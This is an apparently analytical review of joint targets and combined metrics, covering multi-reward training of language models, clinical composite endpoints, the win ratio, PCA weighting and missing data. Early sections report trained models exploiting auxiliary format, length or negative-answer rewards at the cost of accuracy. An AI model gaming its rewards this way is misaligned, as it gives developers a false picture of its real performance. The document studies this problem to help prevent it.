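His evidence is weaker than the controlled comparisons. The runs that removed one behavioural reward at a time are unfinished. One ran out of memory, he paused another, and the third had not started. Two evaluations of the same final agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%, and he has not found out why. That gap is as large as the drop in accuracy that first revealed the exploitation.

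### Weights that change during training

Instead of naming a primary reward, Yuan and colleagues let the weights follow the model's progress. Their method, adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP), raises the weight of a reward that lags behind the others, varies a lot from answer to answer, or has stopped improving. For reward $i$ it computes

$$U_i = \mathrm{sp}\big(5(\bar\mu - \mu_i)\big)\cdot\Big(1 + \frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}\Big)\cdot \mathrm{sp}\big(-5\Delta_i\big)$$

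where $\mu_i$ is the recent average of the reward, $\bar\mu$ the average over all rewards, $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation and $\Delta_i$ the latest change. The function $\mathrm{sp}(u) = \ln(1+e^u)$ turns any number into a positive one. The weights are proportional to $U_i$ and average 1.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 20% of answers are correct, 90% have the right format and 90% have the right length, and that these shares are not changing. If each reward is either 0 or 1, the formula gives correctness a weight of about 2.7 and format and length about 0.14 each. A wrong answer with the right format and length then gets a total reward of about 0.3 instead of 2, and a correct answer with the wrong format and length gets about 2.7 instead of 1.

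Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 10,000 maths problems and tested it on three sets of new problems. The scores in the table are percentages, averaged over the three sets.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

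Training with fixed weights left the model much less accurate than before, while adaptive weights made it somewhat more accurate. Yet the fixed-weight model scores higher in the last column, which Yuan and colleagues label "Overall". That column averages the same three outcomes with equal weights, so it has the same flaw as the training target, and readers will notice the loss of accuracy only if they look at accuracy separately.

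Part of the loss of accuracy came from the training algorithm. With PPO, an older algorithm that does not compare answers within a group, equal fixed weights gave an accuracy of 54.3%, close to that of the untrained model. With GDPO, a version of GRPO that standardises each reward separately, the same weights gave 52.5%. Adaptive weights raised both to between 57% and 58%. The comparison did not include a model trained on accuracy alone, so it does not show whether the format and length rewards were worth including.

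One extra run suggests how much the results vary by chance. Yuan and colleagues started it with more weight on accuracy and then let the method adapt as usual. If the weights were updated at every step, which is the default setting, the different start affected only one step, yet final accuracy was 57.4% instead of 60.7%. Differences of about three points between runs may therefore be noise. Accuracy fell by only slightly more than that when Yuan and colleagues removed one of the three signals from the formula. The gap of 23 points between fixed and adaptive weights is far too large to be explained by such noise.

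On questions that require answers with citations, using adaptive instead of fixed weights raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's correctness from 37.4 to 65.7 and its citation quality from 81.0 to 85.4. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's correctness rose by only 5 points.

When Yuan and colleagues trained on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, all scored by a single reward model, adaptive weights did hardly any better than fixed ones. Fixed weights raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average score from 57.9 to 78.9, and adaptive weights raised it to 79.5. The three scores tend to rise together, so optimising the easiest one does not come at the expense of the others. However, the same reward model also produced the test scores, so the test could not have detected whether training had exploited that reward model's flaws.

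Adaptive weighting favours accuracy in the maths experiments because accuracy is the hardest reward to earn, not because it matters most. In Li and colleagues' experiment with negative answers, the starting model gave such answers only 0.7% of the time. The reward for negative answers would therefore lag badly, and adaptive weighting would increase its weight, probably making the collapse worse. Nobody seems to have tried this combination. Yuan and colleagues let developers add a fixed preference for one reward, and they state that the method does not check whether the rewards are valid.

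### Larger models and longer runs

Most of these language models have between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems are thought to have. The largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 30 billion, and Li and colleagues report that it too collapsed when they added the reward for negative answers, and became unstable with the one for brevity. There are theoretical reasons to expect different results at larger scale, but the direction is unclear. A stronger model solves more problems, so $\rho$ is closer to 1 and the incentive to guess is weaker. With $\eta$ at 0.1, the gap between the two behaviours under a plain sum is 0.63 when $\rho$ is 0.3 and 0.045 when $\rho$ is 0.95. But developers tend to train stronger models on harder problems, which lowers $\rho$, and a stronger model may also learn tricks that a small one would never produce.

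The length of the runs matters just as much, because several remedies worked only at first. Putting a smaller weight on the absurd reward delayed the collapse, as did adding a second reward for the image generators. A developer who stopped before the collapse would have reported that the problem was solved. Gating and adaptive weights were still working when the experiments ended, and a proof in a simplified model also supports gating. Runs several times as long, repeated from different random starts, would show whether these two methods prevent the collapse or only delay it.

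The auxiliary rewards were also unusually crude. A limit of 200 tokens is harsh for problems on which a model trained for correctness needs 328 on average, and no developer would reward negative answers. A gentler reward might do less harm, but nobody has established how mild it must be. Yuan and colleagues used a gradual length reward with up to 3,000 tokens per answer and still saw a collapse, which suggests that harsh limits are not the only cause.

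Finally, gating worked in tasks where a program can check the answer. No program can do this for a request for advice or a summary, so developers would have to use a learned reward as the anchor. All the auxiliary credit would then depend on a proxy that training can over-optimise, as in the 2022 curve.

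## Studies of how people choose and read joint targets

Gating requires somebody to choose the primary reward. Every joint target also requires people to choose the outcomes and the rule for combining them, and then to interpret the combined number. One controlled experiment has examined how people choose target variables, and clinical trials provide a long record of how researchers report and interpret combined outcomes.

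### Choosing a target with accuracy on display

In *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) asked 48 students to choose target variables for a predictive model. All had taken at least a course or tutorial in machine learning. They played data scientists in a university's student affairs office during the COVID-19 pandemic. In one task, the office wanted to find students with mental health problems and offer them therapy. In the other, it wanted to offer tutoring to students whose academic work was suffering.

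The data had no column for either goal, so participants had to build a proxy from ten yes-or-no survey answers. For mental health, these ranged from frequent worry about one's mental health to frequent hand-washing. Participants could use a single answer or join two with "or", so that a student counted as a case if either answer was yes. This gave 55 candidate targets, made up of 10 single answers and 45 pairs. For each candidate, the software could quickly train a model and display its sensitivity, which is the share of actual cases the model identifies. Guo and colleagues arranged the data so that the most relevant answers were the hardest to predict. They told participants that relevance and sensitivity both mattered, but not how to weigh them.

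The software came in four versions. The baseline version let participants build and test candidates but recommended none. The other three also listed candidates in a recommended order. One put the most relevant first, one put those with the highest sensitivity first, and one put those that were Pareto optimal on both measures first. A language model estimated relevance by comparing the wording of each candidate with the wording of the goal, and it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. Only the relevance and Pareto versions displayed the relevance score. Each participant did both tasks, with a different version for each, so 24 people used each version.

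The table gives the differences between the targets that participants finally chose, measured as Hedges' g (the difference between two averages in units of the typical spread). The last column uses scores based on the participants' own comparisons of candidates instead of the language model's relevance scores.

| Comparison | Sensitivity | Relevance, language model | Relevance, participants |
|---|---|---|---|
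| Sensitivity list against Pareto list | +1.13 | −1.34 | −0.84 |
| Sensitivity list against relevance list | +0.84 | −1.33 | −0.78 |
| No list against Pareto list | +0.84 | −1.16 | −0.75 |

These are large effects. If the scores followed bell curves, a difference of 1.34 would mean that a random choice from the Pareto group was more relevant than a random choice from the sensitivity group about 83% of the time. But the scores in the language model's column probably exaggerate the benefit, because they rate participants on a number that two of the versions had shown them. With the participants' own judgments, the figure falls to about 72%, and the last difference in the table is just short of statistical significance by the usual standard.

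The baseline group is the most informative because no ranking pushed its participants in either direction. On average, they began with highly relevant candidates and moved towards less relevant ones with higher sensitivity as they tested more. Guo and colleagues call this "performance bias". They suggest that a number on the screen is easier to track and improve than relevance, which takes thought to judge. The participants seem not to have noticed the drift. All four groups rated their final choices as "moderately relevant", and their confidence did not differ significantly between versions.

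Giving up some relevance can be reasonable. Guo and colleagues give the example of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Doctors would like to predict it twelve hours ahead, but a model that predicts it three hours ahead may be more useful if its warnings are reliable. The experiment also had no record of which students needed therapy, so it can't show that the less relevant targets would have led to worse help. It was designed so that relevance and sensitivity conflicted. The participants were students, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that experts might be less willing to give up relevance.

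### More forms, more room for drift

The participants could join at most two answers, and only with "or". Joining any number of the ten would have given them 1,023 candidate targets, and a weighted sum with weights in steps of one tenth would have given them 92,378. A developer who searches that many targets for one that a model predicts well is likely to find one, whether or not it has much to do with the goal.

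Weights also let the drift happen gradually. Suppose a model can explain 25% of the variance of a relevant outcome and 64% of the variance of an irrelevant one, and that the two outcomes and their predictions are unrelated. If the developer shifts weight from the relevant outcome to the irrelevant one, lowering the first weight from 1 to 0.7, 0.5 and then 0.3, the share of the target's variance that the model explains rises from 25% to 31%, 45% and then 58%. Each change looks like a modest improvement in the model, and the developer never has to decide openly to predict something else.

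Joining outcomes with "or" can raise sensitivity even when the model has learned nothing. If 40% of students answer yes to one question and 40% to another, and the answers are unrelated, 64% answer yes to at least one. If a model with no useful features predicts "yes" whenever the chance of a yes is above one half, it would flag nobody for either question alone and everybody for the combined target, so its sensitivity would rise from 0% to 100%. Developers can catch this by also counting false alarms, but a team that checks only sensitivity would prefer the broader target.

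The experiment suggests that displaying an estimate of relevance next to the accuracy would partly remedy the problem. Developers could also choose the outcomes and their weights before seeing how well a model predicts those outcomes. Clinical researchers do something similar when they register a trial's main outcome in advance. This prevents them from choosing a convenient outcome afterwards, but readers still have to interpret the registered one.

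### Composite endpoints

A composite endpoint counts a patient as having an event if any of several events occurs, such as death, a stroke or a heart attack. This combines labels with "or", the same rule the students used. *Unstable Angina as a Component of Primary Composite Endpoints* explains that, as heart patients live longer, a trial that counted only deaths would need a great many patients or years of follow-up. A trial with a composite endpoint records more events, so it can detect an effect sooner.

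In this invented trial with 100 patients in each group, each patient counts once:

| | Control | Treatment | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died | 8 | 10 | 1.25 |
| Stayed in hospital | 32 | 20 | 0.625 |
| Either (the composite) | 40 | 30 | 0.75 |

The composite falls by 25% while deaths rise by 25%. A report that the treatment "reduced death or hospital stays by 25%" would be accurate, but many readers would think fewer patients died.

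The composite's relative risk is an average of the other two, weighted by how common each event is in the control group (0.2 × 1.25 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.75). Hospital stays have four times the weight of deaths because they are four times as common. The composite also counts a death and a hospital stay equally. The treatment causes 2 extra deaths and prevents 12 stays, so anyone who thinks a death is worse than six hospital stays should reject it.

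With so few deaths, the difference between 8 and 10 could easily be chance. In a trial ten times as large with the same percentages, chance could not plausibly explain the fall in the composite from 400 to 300, but a gap as large as the one between 80 and 100 deaths would still arise by chance about one time in eight. A trial can therefore show clearly that a treatment reduces the composite while its effect on deaths remains unknown.

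### What reviews of trials have found

In trials, the milder events often contribute most to the composite result. *Sample size requirement in trials that use the composite endpoint*, a review of 63 cardiovascular trials, found that the most common composite combined death, heart attack and revascularisation (a procedure to reopen or bypass a blocked artery). Revascularisation was clinically the least important of the three, yet it had the highest event rate and the largest treatment effect. *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* cites an earlier review with a similar result, in which death often had the lowest event rate and the smallest treatment effect, if any.

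Silva, Conceição and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence of bias attributable to composite outcome in clinical trials*, examined 91 trials from 2019 and 2020 whose composites included death from any cause. They compared the two relative risks with an index:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\ln(\text{relative risk of the composite})}{\ln(\text{relative risk of death})}$$

The index is 1 if the treatment affects both equally. A value between 0 and 1 means the composite understates the effect on deaths, and a negative value means the two effects point in opposite directions. The invented trial has an index of −1.29. Silva and colleagues concluded that the index differed from 1 in 23 of the 91 trials. The composite understated the effect on deaths in 17 of them and showed an effect in the opposite direction in the other six.

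One of the six reversals came from a trial whose composite was stroke or death. The treatment group had fewer composite events than the control group (303 compared with 362) but more deaths (36 compared with 27). Researchers use composites to make effects easier to detect, but in another trial, of hydrocortisone for premature babies, adding a chronic lung disease to the composite hid a benefit. Deaths fell by about a third, while the composite fell by only 5%, which was not statistically significant.

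The estimate of a quarter is uncertain because many of these trials had few deaths. In 21 of the 23, the composite's relative risk lies within the 95% confidence interval for deaths, so chance could account for much of the mismatch. Silva and colleagues found no trial in which the composite clearly overstated the effect on deaths, but their index is poorly suited to finding one. If a treatment prevents hospital stays but has almost no effect on deaths, the index divides by a number close to zero, and the result is too uncertain to distinguish from 1.

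Their findings on reporting do not depend on this index. Only six of the 91 articles mentioned a discrepancy between the composite and deaths, and only two based their conclusions on something other than the composite. In critical care, *Composite outcome measures in high-impact critical care randomised controlled trials* found that only 65% of the trials fully reported every component, so readers of the rest cannot do the calculation themselves. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a set of reporting guidelines, encourages authors to give the treatment effect on each component separately.

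Limiting the number of components may not help much. *Bias in the Composite Outcomes of Kidney-Cardio Protective Trials* found that neither the number nor the type of components explained how far composites differed from the reference outcome. The frequency of that outcome and the size of the composite's effect were better predictors. Composites are easiest to interpret when their components are about equally important, occur about equally often and respond similarly to treatment. A hospital's joint target that combines costs, illnesses and emergency visits would be unlikely to meet all three conditions.

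*Composite end points and competing risks analysis* warns of a halo effect, in which readers see a good composite result and assume that every component improved. This is plausible, but the reviews examined articles rather than readers, so they show that articles are often easy to misread but cannot show how many doctors misread them.

### Comparing patients in pairs

Ordinary composite outcomes usually count only each patient's first event. *The win ratio in cardiology trials* (Pocock, Gregson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of EMPEROR-Preserved, a trial of the drug empagliflozin in 5,988 patients with heart failure. Counting only first events left out 148 cardiovascular deaths that followed a hospital stay, almost a third of all cardiovascular deaths in the trial. Giving deaths a larger weight would reflect their importance, but researchers have struggled to agree on the weights.

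The win ratio, introduced in 2012, requires researchers only to rank the outcomes by importance. They compare every treated patient with every control patient. If one died earlier during the time both were under observation, the other wins. If neither died, the patient who stayed out of hospital longer wins, and if neither went to hospital, the pair is tied. The win ratio is the number of pairs won by treated patients divided by the number won by control patients.

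The invented trial has 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs. Without dates, two patients with the same kind of event have to count as tied.

| Decided by | Treated patient wins | Control patient wins | Difference, as a share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 8 × 90 = 720 | 10 × 92 = 920 | −2.0% |
| Hospital stay | 32 × 70 = 2,240 | 20 × 60 = 1,200 | +10.4% |
| Total | 2,960 | 2,120 | +8.4% |

The win ratio is 2,960/2,120 = 1.40, so it still favours the treatment. Death outranks a hospital stay within each pair, but most pairs contain no death, and hospital stays decide many of those. If the treatment group had 16 deaths, twice as many as the control group, and the same 20 hospital stays, the win ratio would be 1.02. The ordinary composite would favour the treatment with up to 19 deaths in the treatment group. The ranking gives deaths somewhat more influence than the composite does, but far less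 than most people would expect from a rule that puts death first.

The last column of the table is more helpful than the ratio because it shows that the treatment does worse on deaths and better on hospital stays. Pocock and colleagues recommend reporting this win difference alongside the ratio, and use it to explain which outcomes drive the results of real trials. In PARTNER, which tested a new kind of heart-valve replacement in very ill patients, the win ratio was 1.87, and deaths contributed 18.6 percentage points of the 26.8-point win difference. In EMPEROR-Preserved, the win ratio was 1.25, but 75.6% of the pairs were tied and the win difference was only 1.9 points, most of it from hospital stays.

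Adding more levels can bring back the original problem. EMPULSE, another trial of empagliflozin, ranked deaths first, then the number of heart-failure events, the time to the first such event, and the change in a symptom score. After the first three levels, 69.5% of pairs were still tied, so the symptom score contributed more than half of the total win difference. Symptoms are important in their own right, but readers who saw death ranked first might assume that it had decided most of the comparisons. The order of importance is also a value judgment, and *Treatment effects in contemporary cardiovascular pharmacotherapy* notes that fixing it in advance may be a limitation.

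### Weights that come from the data

When people cannot agree on weights, a calculation that produces them automatically is attractive. The surrogate index does this from records of a long-term outcome. Principal component analysis (PCA) does not need such records. It takes several standardised outcomes and finds the weights that make their weighted sum vary as much as possible from person to person:

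$$\max_{w}\ \sum_{j}\sum_{k} w_j\, w_k\, r_{jk} \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_k w_k^2 = 1$$

Here $r_{jk}$ is the correlation between outcomes $j$ and $k$. The condition on the right stops the weights from growing without limit.

Because the formula contains only correlations, the weights measure how closely each outcome follows the main pattern in the data, not how important the outcome is. Suppose a hospital records three measures of cost, with correlations of 0.9 between them, and one measure of pain that is unrelated to cost. PCA gives each cost measure a weight of 0.58 and pain a weight of zero. The result is a cost index that excludes pain only because pain is unrelated to the other three measures.

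PCA can also give an outcome a negative weight. *Aggregating treatment effects across multiple outcomes* (Lau, 2026) gives the example of a wealth index based on the animals that households own. Farmers with more cows may have less money for goats, so the numbers of cows and goats can be negatively correlated. PCA then gives one animal a weight of 0.71 and the other −0.71. If an aid programme raised both numbers by 0.3 standard deviations, every household could be richer, but the average effect on the index would be zero.

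Even the direction of the index is arbitrary, because reversing the sign of every weight leaves the variance unchanged. Statistical packages use different conventions to choose it. Stata makes the sum of the weights positive, Matlab makes the largest weight positive, and a standard function in R makes the first outcome's weight positive or zero. With the R function, the order of the columns can therefore determine whether a programme appears to help or harm.

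Lau found this problem in a published experiment. During the pandemic, researchers in Ghana randomly assigned poor households to receive either eight cash payments or only the first, and used PCA to combine six outcomes into an index of social distancing. The payments raised the index, and the effect was significant at the 1% level, but no single outcome showed an effect significant at that level. Two outcomes had negative weights. Mask-wearing had the most negative weight and the largest negative treatment effect, so a decline in mask-wearing counted as more social distancing. Lau repeated the analysis in R, listing each outcome first in turn. Some orders gave a positive effect and others a negative one, all significant at the 1% level.

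A negative weight on masks could be defensible, since people who stay at home need them less, but the researchers would have to justify it with more than a correlation. With equal weights on the standardised outcomes, the effect was smaller and not significant even at the 10% level. A third common method, which gives less weight to outcomes that largely duplicate others, led to the same conclusion, though it can also produce negative weights.

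In five leading economics journals between 2020 and 2024, Lau counted 30 articles that used PCA to combine outcomes, 33 that used equal weights and 23 that used the third method. PCA causes fewer problems when all the outcomes are positively correlated with one another, because the weights then all have the same sign. The index can be a reasonable summary of what the outcomes have in common, but researchers still have to show that this is what they want to measure.

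Lau proposes non-negative weights that sum to one, chosen to balance chance variation in the estimated effects against error from outcomes that measure the underlying concept badly. If the second kind of error could be very large and nobody knows which outcomes it affects most, equal weights are the safest choice.

In the Ghanaian data, Lau's method gave a positive but non-significant effect. The effect became significant at the 5% level only under strong assumptions, for example that mask-wearing and visits from outsiders were at least five times as misleading as the other four outcomes. Readers can dispute an assumption like this, but PCA weights don't provide a comparable one.

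### Keeping the metrics separate

People could keep the outcomes separate, since combined numbers are so easy to misread. In *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) recommend a slate of metrics, meaning several separate measures that together give a fuller picture than any one of them. They also recommend combining the slate with qualitative accounts and involving a range of people, including those whom the system will affect most. Their later version, *Reliance on metrics is a fundamental challenge for AI* (2022), supports the proposal with cases such as essay-grading software that gave high marks to sophisticated nonsense and an algorithm that led to well-loved teachers being fired.

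Experience with clinical trials supports reporting each outcome separately. In the invented trial, reporting deaths and hospital stays side by side makes the conflict between them clear, while the composite and the win ratio both hide it. Averaging three scores similarly hid the language models' loss of accuracy. Qualitative accounts can also reveal harms that no metric in the set measures.

However, a slate does not determine which option to choose. A hospital with 100 places has to put some patients ahead of others, and a training algorithm needs a single number for each answer. Pareto optimality settles the choice when one option is better on every metric, but this becomes rare as metrics are added. If the metrics are unrelated, the chance that one of two options is better on all $K$ of them is $2/2^K$, which is one half for two metrics, one eighth for four and about 0.2% for ten. Correlated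 metrics agree more often, but they also provide less separate information.

People who choose between the remaining options, like the farmer picking a diet, act as if they had weights, even if they never state any. Some students in Guo and colleagues' experiment simplified the task by first discarding candidates that ranked low on one measure and then choosing among the rest by the other. One participant said that this was easier than weighing the two together. This shortcut can exclude the best compromise. Another student, using the list ranked by sensitivity, found his preferred target on the fifth page and said that with less patience he would have missed it.

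Judging case by case lets the balance between outcomes vary from case to case, which a fixed formula cannot do. But two reviewers may treat similar patients differently, and neither patient can find out which balance the reviewer applied. Developers can use a joint target to train a model or rank patients, and still judge the results by separate metrics, including some that were not part of the target. The hospital has to justify the balance it chose only for patients whose selection would change under different weights, and this is easier if it wrote the weights down beforehand.

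## Statistical studies of the data a joint target needs

A hospital that has agreed on its outcomes and written down their weights may still lack the data to train a model. Records have gaps, and the outcomes may come from different departments, samples or years. The harm from the gaps depends partly on the stage at which developers combine the outcomes.

### What each method requires

A combined label can be computed only for cases where every outcome is known. Suppose a hospital combines three outcomes, each missing for 20% of patients, at random and independently. Only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of patients would have all three, and with ten such outcomes only 11% would have all ten. If the same patients lack every outcome, perhaps because they moved away, 80% of the sample remains. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* warns that a few missing values in each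 of several variables can exclude a large number of patients.

In prediction combination, each model can use the 80% of patients who have its own outcome. Random errors in the estimates shrink with the square root of the sample size, so they would be about a fifth smaller than with 51%. For a weighted sum, developers lose nothing in principle by training the models separately, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values:

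$$E\Big[\sum_k w_k z^{(k)} \,\Big|\, x\Big] = \sum_k w_k\, E\big[z^{(k)} \,\big|\, x\big]$$

The models for each outcome can be trained on different patients. Developers could learn about costs from an insurer's records and about illnesses from a hospital's, provided that both sources contain the same features and cover similar people. This does not work if the target multiplies the outcomes or combines them with an "or" rule, because it then depends on how often the outcomes occur together in one patient.

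Loss combination can also use incomplete cases by leaving out the error terms for missing outcomes, but this changes the effective weights. With squared errors and outcomes missing at random, each outcome's effective weight is proportional to its stated weight times the share of cases that have it. If three outcomes have equal stated weights and are available for 100%, 50% and 20% of cases, their effective weights are 0.59, 0.29 and 0.12. Dividing each stated weight by the share of cases with that outcome corrects this.

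### Labels from half-known outcomes

Pham, White and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of methods for analyzing a binary composite endpoint*, prove that labelling a case whenever the known outcomes settle an "or" rule generally biases the result, even when outcomes are missing purely by chance. For example, this approach would correctly label a patient who has died as "died or gone to hospital" even if the hospital records were missing.

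In an invented example, a hospital studies two independent yes-or-no outcomes in 1,000 patients. Each outcome is "yes" for 20% of them. The hospital knows the first outcome for every patient and the second for a random half.

| How the hospital treats the missing outcome | Patients used | Share with a "yes" on either outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing missing (the true share) | 1,000 | 36% |
| Use only patients with both outcomes | 500 | 36% |
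| Use every patient whose label is certain | 600 | 47% |
| Count a missing outcome as "no" | 1,000 | 28% |

In the third row, the hospital gains 100 patients whose first outcome is "yes" but drops the 400 whose first outcome is "no", so the extra data make the estimate worse.

Pham and colleagues found signs of the same bias in TOPPS, a trial of preventive platelet transfusions in 600 people with blood cancers. The main outcome was any bleeding within 30 days, and some daily checks were missing. When they divided the month into six blocks, 77% of participants had complete data, and the known blocks were enough to settle the label for 86%. Two methods relied on these settled labels. One dropped the remaining 14%, and the other estimated their labels. These two methods gave the largest differences between the groups and, by an ordinary test for a difference, the only significant ones. The other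 methods gave results close to those of the original trial.

### When groups have different gaps

Many medical models use test results as labels and count untested patients as healthy. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) examines the effects of testing one group less often than another. Suppose that 20% of the patients in each of two groups have a disease, and that doctors test 90% of the sick patients in one group but only 50% in the other. The disease rates in the labels will be 18% and 10%. A model trained on these labels with inputs that distinguish the groups, such as postcode, will underestimate the risk of the less-tested group. If doctors then use its scores to decide whom to test, they will continue to miss sick patients in that group.

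Unequal testing does not always favour one group. Chang and colleagues show that if the features have the same distribution in both groups and predict the disease equally well, the model ranks patients equally well in both. In the example, it would estimate the average risk at 14% for each group, which is too low by the same amount for both. They call this case idealised because features such as income or access to care usually differ between groups.

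A biased outcome distorts a joint target in proportion to its weight. If the biased outcome is medical costs, for example, adding another outcome helps only if it depends less on access to care than costs do.

Dropping incomplete cases can cause bias too. According to *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* (Hughes, Heron and colleagues, 2019), most regression models give unbiased results from complete cases if, among people with the same features, the chance of being complete does not depend on the outcome. Older patients can have more missing data without causing bias, as long as age is a feature. But suppose that 20% of patients with certain features become seriously ill, and the hospital follows up only half of them, compared with 90% of the rest. Only about 12% of the complete cases will be ill.

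### What imputation assumes

Imputation replaces each missing value with an estimate based on the patient's other data. In multiple imputation, researchers do this several times with random variation, analyse each completed dataset and pool the results, so the margin of error reflects uncertainty about the missing values.

Most imputation methods assume that data are "missing at random". This means that whether a value is missing may depend on things the researchers have recorded, such as age, but not on the missing value itself once they account for those things. If depressed people skip a questionnaire about depression, and nothing else in the records reveals that they are depressed, imputation will underestimate how depressed they are. Researchers cannot test this assumption from the data, because they would need the missing values to do so.

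Dropping cases with missing data can lead to different conclusions than imputing the missing values. *Socioeconomic factors associated with multimorbidity among undocumented migrants* studied migrants in Geneva, where data were missing more often for some legal statuses than for others. Among complete cases, gaining legal status had a significant association with cardiovascular illness, but this disappeared after imputation. For mental health, an association appeared only after imputation. A joint health target built from these records would depend on how missing data were handled, and few readers of the final score would know about that choice.

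Developers also have to decide whether to impute each outcome or the finished label. Pham and colleagues favour imputing each outcome, because this uses everything known about the case. O'Keeffe, Farewell and colleagues (2016) add in *Multiple Imputation of Missing Composite Outcomes in Longitudinal Data* that a combined outcome can have an odd distribution that is hard to model. But imputing each outcome means reproducing how the outcomes relate to each other, and possibly how those relations differ between groups. In TOPPS, one version of the procedure failed with only six blocks.

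For prediction, imputing an outcome from the features alone adds no information beyond what the complete cases contain. Other outcomes can add information. If a patient's emergency visits are known but costs are missing, the visits carry information about the costs that the features lack. Imputation can also be unfair. *Fairness without Imputation* (2021) shows, for missing features, that even the best imputation can be less accurate for one group when values within each group are missing purely by chance.

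*When and how should multiple imputation be used for handling missing data*, a guide for clinical trials, gives a rule of thumb that researchers can ignore missing data below about 5% if no particular kind of patient is dropping out. A joint target can exceed that threshold even when none of its outcomes does on its own. For example, if three outcomes are each missing 5% of their values independently, 14% of cases are incomplete.

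### When several outcomes save data

Multi-task learning can reduce the data needed for each outcome if the outcomes depend on the same causes. In an early test, Tsoumakas, Spyromitros-Xioufis and colleagues created up to 500 artificial targets, each a randomly weighted sum of a few real outcomes (*Multi-Target Regression via Random Linear Target Combinations*, 2014). They trained a model to predict each artificial target, then solved the resulting equations to get predictions for the real outcomes. Each real outcome appears in many of the sums, so errors partly cancel.

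The experiments used 12 datasets, on subjects such as air fares, river flow and employment in US cities, with 2 to 16 outcomes each. The method beat separate models on 10 of the 12, but with two outcomes per sum it cut the error by only 1% to 7%, and it did slightly worse on both river datasets. Whether the advantage is statistically significant depends on the test. Two of the ten wins are weak evidence for the method, because on the solar-flare datasets every method predicted worse than always guessing the average.

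Sums of two or three outcomes worked best. On the 2010 employment data, including all 16 outcomes in every sum produced an error 23% larger than that of separate models. Tsoumakas and colleagues had expected this, because a sum of many weakly related outcomes is harder to predict. The result is a reason for caution when combining labels, although a developer who wants only the joint score does not have to recover the separate outcomes from it.

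*Component-Wise Boosting of Targets for Multi-Output Prediction* (Au, Schalk and colleagues, 2019) trained a separate model for each outcome, then used all the predictions to improve each one. Average error was lower than with the separate models on 4 of 10 datasets with numerical outcomes and on none of the 4 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The clearest gain, from 0.26 to 0.20, was on a dataset of just 49 water-quality records.

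In data on concrete, the error for compressive strength fell from 0.31 to 0.22, but Au and colleagues found that the second-stage model used only the first-stage prediction of strength itself. The whole gain came from rescaling that prediction rather than from sharing information between outcomes. A fair comparison would therefore give the single-outcome model the same second stage. Where studies haven't done this, some of the published gains from joint training may also come from rescaling.

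Newer work is just as mixed. *Improving Predictions of Molecular Properties*, a 2025 paper on chemical data, gives a sense of the possible savings.

That paper uses the example of ToxCast, a collection of toxicity tests with many missing results. The tests have an average of 2,235 results each, while a model trained on all of them together can use about 1.38 million. Most of those results are useless for any particular test, and weighting them by the correlations between tests leaves the equivalent of 18,681, about eight times what a separate model would have. This figure is an estimate of the available information, not a measured gain in accuracy.

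*BayesAME* (2026) studies how to estimate AI models' performance from a limited number of evaluations. Estimating ten models jointly took fewer evaluations than estimating each alone when the models behaved alike, but was slightly worse when they did not. In *Neuromorphic Readout for Hadron Calorimeters* (2025), a study of particle detectors, networks that predicted several properties at once did about as well as networks that predicted only one.

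Joint training may still help when outcomes are only weakly correlated. *Neural Multivariate Regression* (2025) reports advantages even on datasets where the outcomes have correlations of about −0.01. Uncorrelated outcomes can still share causes. If one outcome is the sum of two hidden causes and another is their difference, the outcomes can be uncorrelated, yet a model that has learned to detect the two causes can predict both.

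### Denoising the outcomes of a cash-transfer programme

Social programmes often have many noisy outcomes and few participants. Nwankwo, Jordan and Zhou (2024), in *Reduced-Rank Multi-objective Policy Learning and Optimization*, assume that the outcomes all reflect a small number of hidden factors, such as a household's general prosperity. Their model predicts the factors from the features and the outcomes from the factors:

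$$y = A(Bx) + \text{noise}$$

Here $x$ lists a household's features, $B$ turns them into factors and $A$ turns the factors into outcomes. With 36 features and 7 outcomes, separate linear regressions have 36 × 7 = 252 coefficients to estimate. A model with two factors has 2 × (36 + 7) = 86, so random variation in the data distorts its estimates less, provided that the assumption is right.

The case study applied the model to a randomised trial of an anti-poverty programme covering 4,139 households in Niger, Senegal, Mauritania and Burkina Faso. The aim was to learn a rule for deciding which households should get the full package of support. The seven outcomes included wages, food consumption and savings. The decision-maker has to supply the weight for each outcome. Here, one outcome had a weight of 8.28 and the other six together had 3.30, so the joint target mostly reflected the first.

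The table gives the variance of the estimated value of one allocation rule on new households (lower is better). Weighting by treatment uses the households whose random assignment matches the rule, and counts them more heavily to make up for the others.

| Way of estimating the rule's value | Raw outcomes | Separate regressions | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcomes only | | 4.4 | 4.4 |
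| Weighting by treatment | 111.7 | 8.4 | 5.0 |
| Weighting with a correction to reduce noise | 111.2 | 2.8 | 5.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from replacing raw outcomes with predictions, which separate regressions also do. Compared with those regressions, the joint model does better in one row, the same in another and worse in the last. Low variance also doesn't guarantee accuracy, and Nwankwo and colleagues acknowledge that the bias is unknown in real data.

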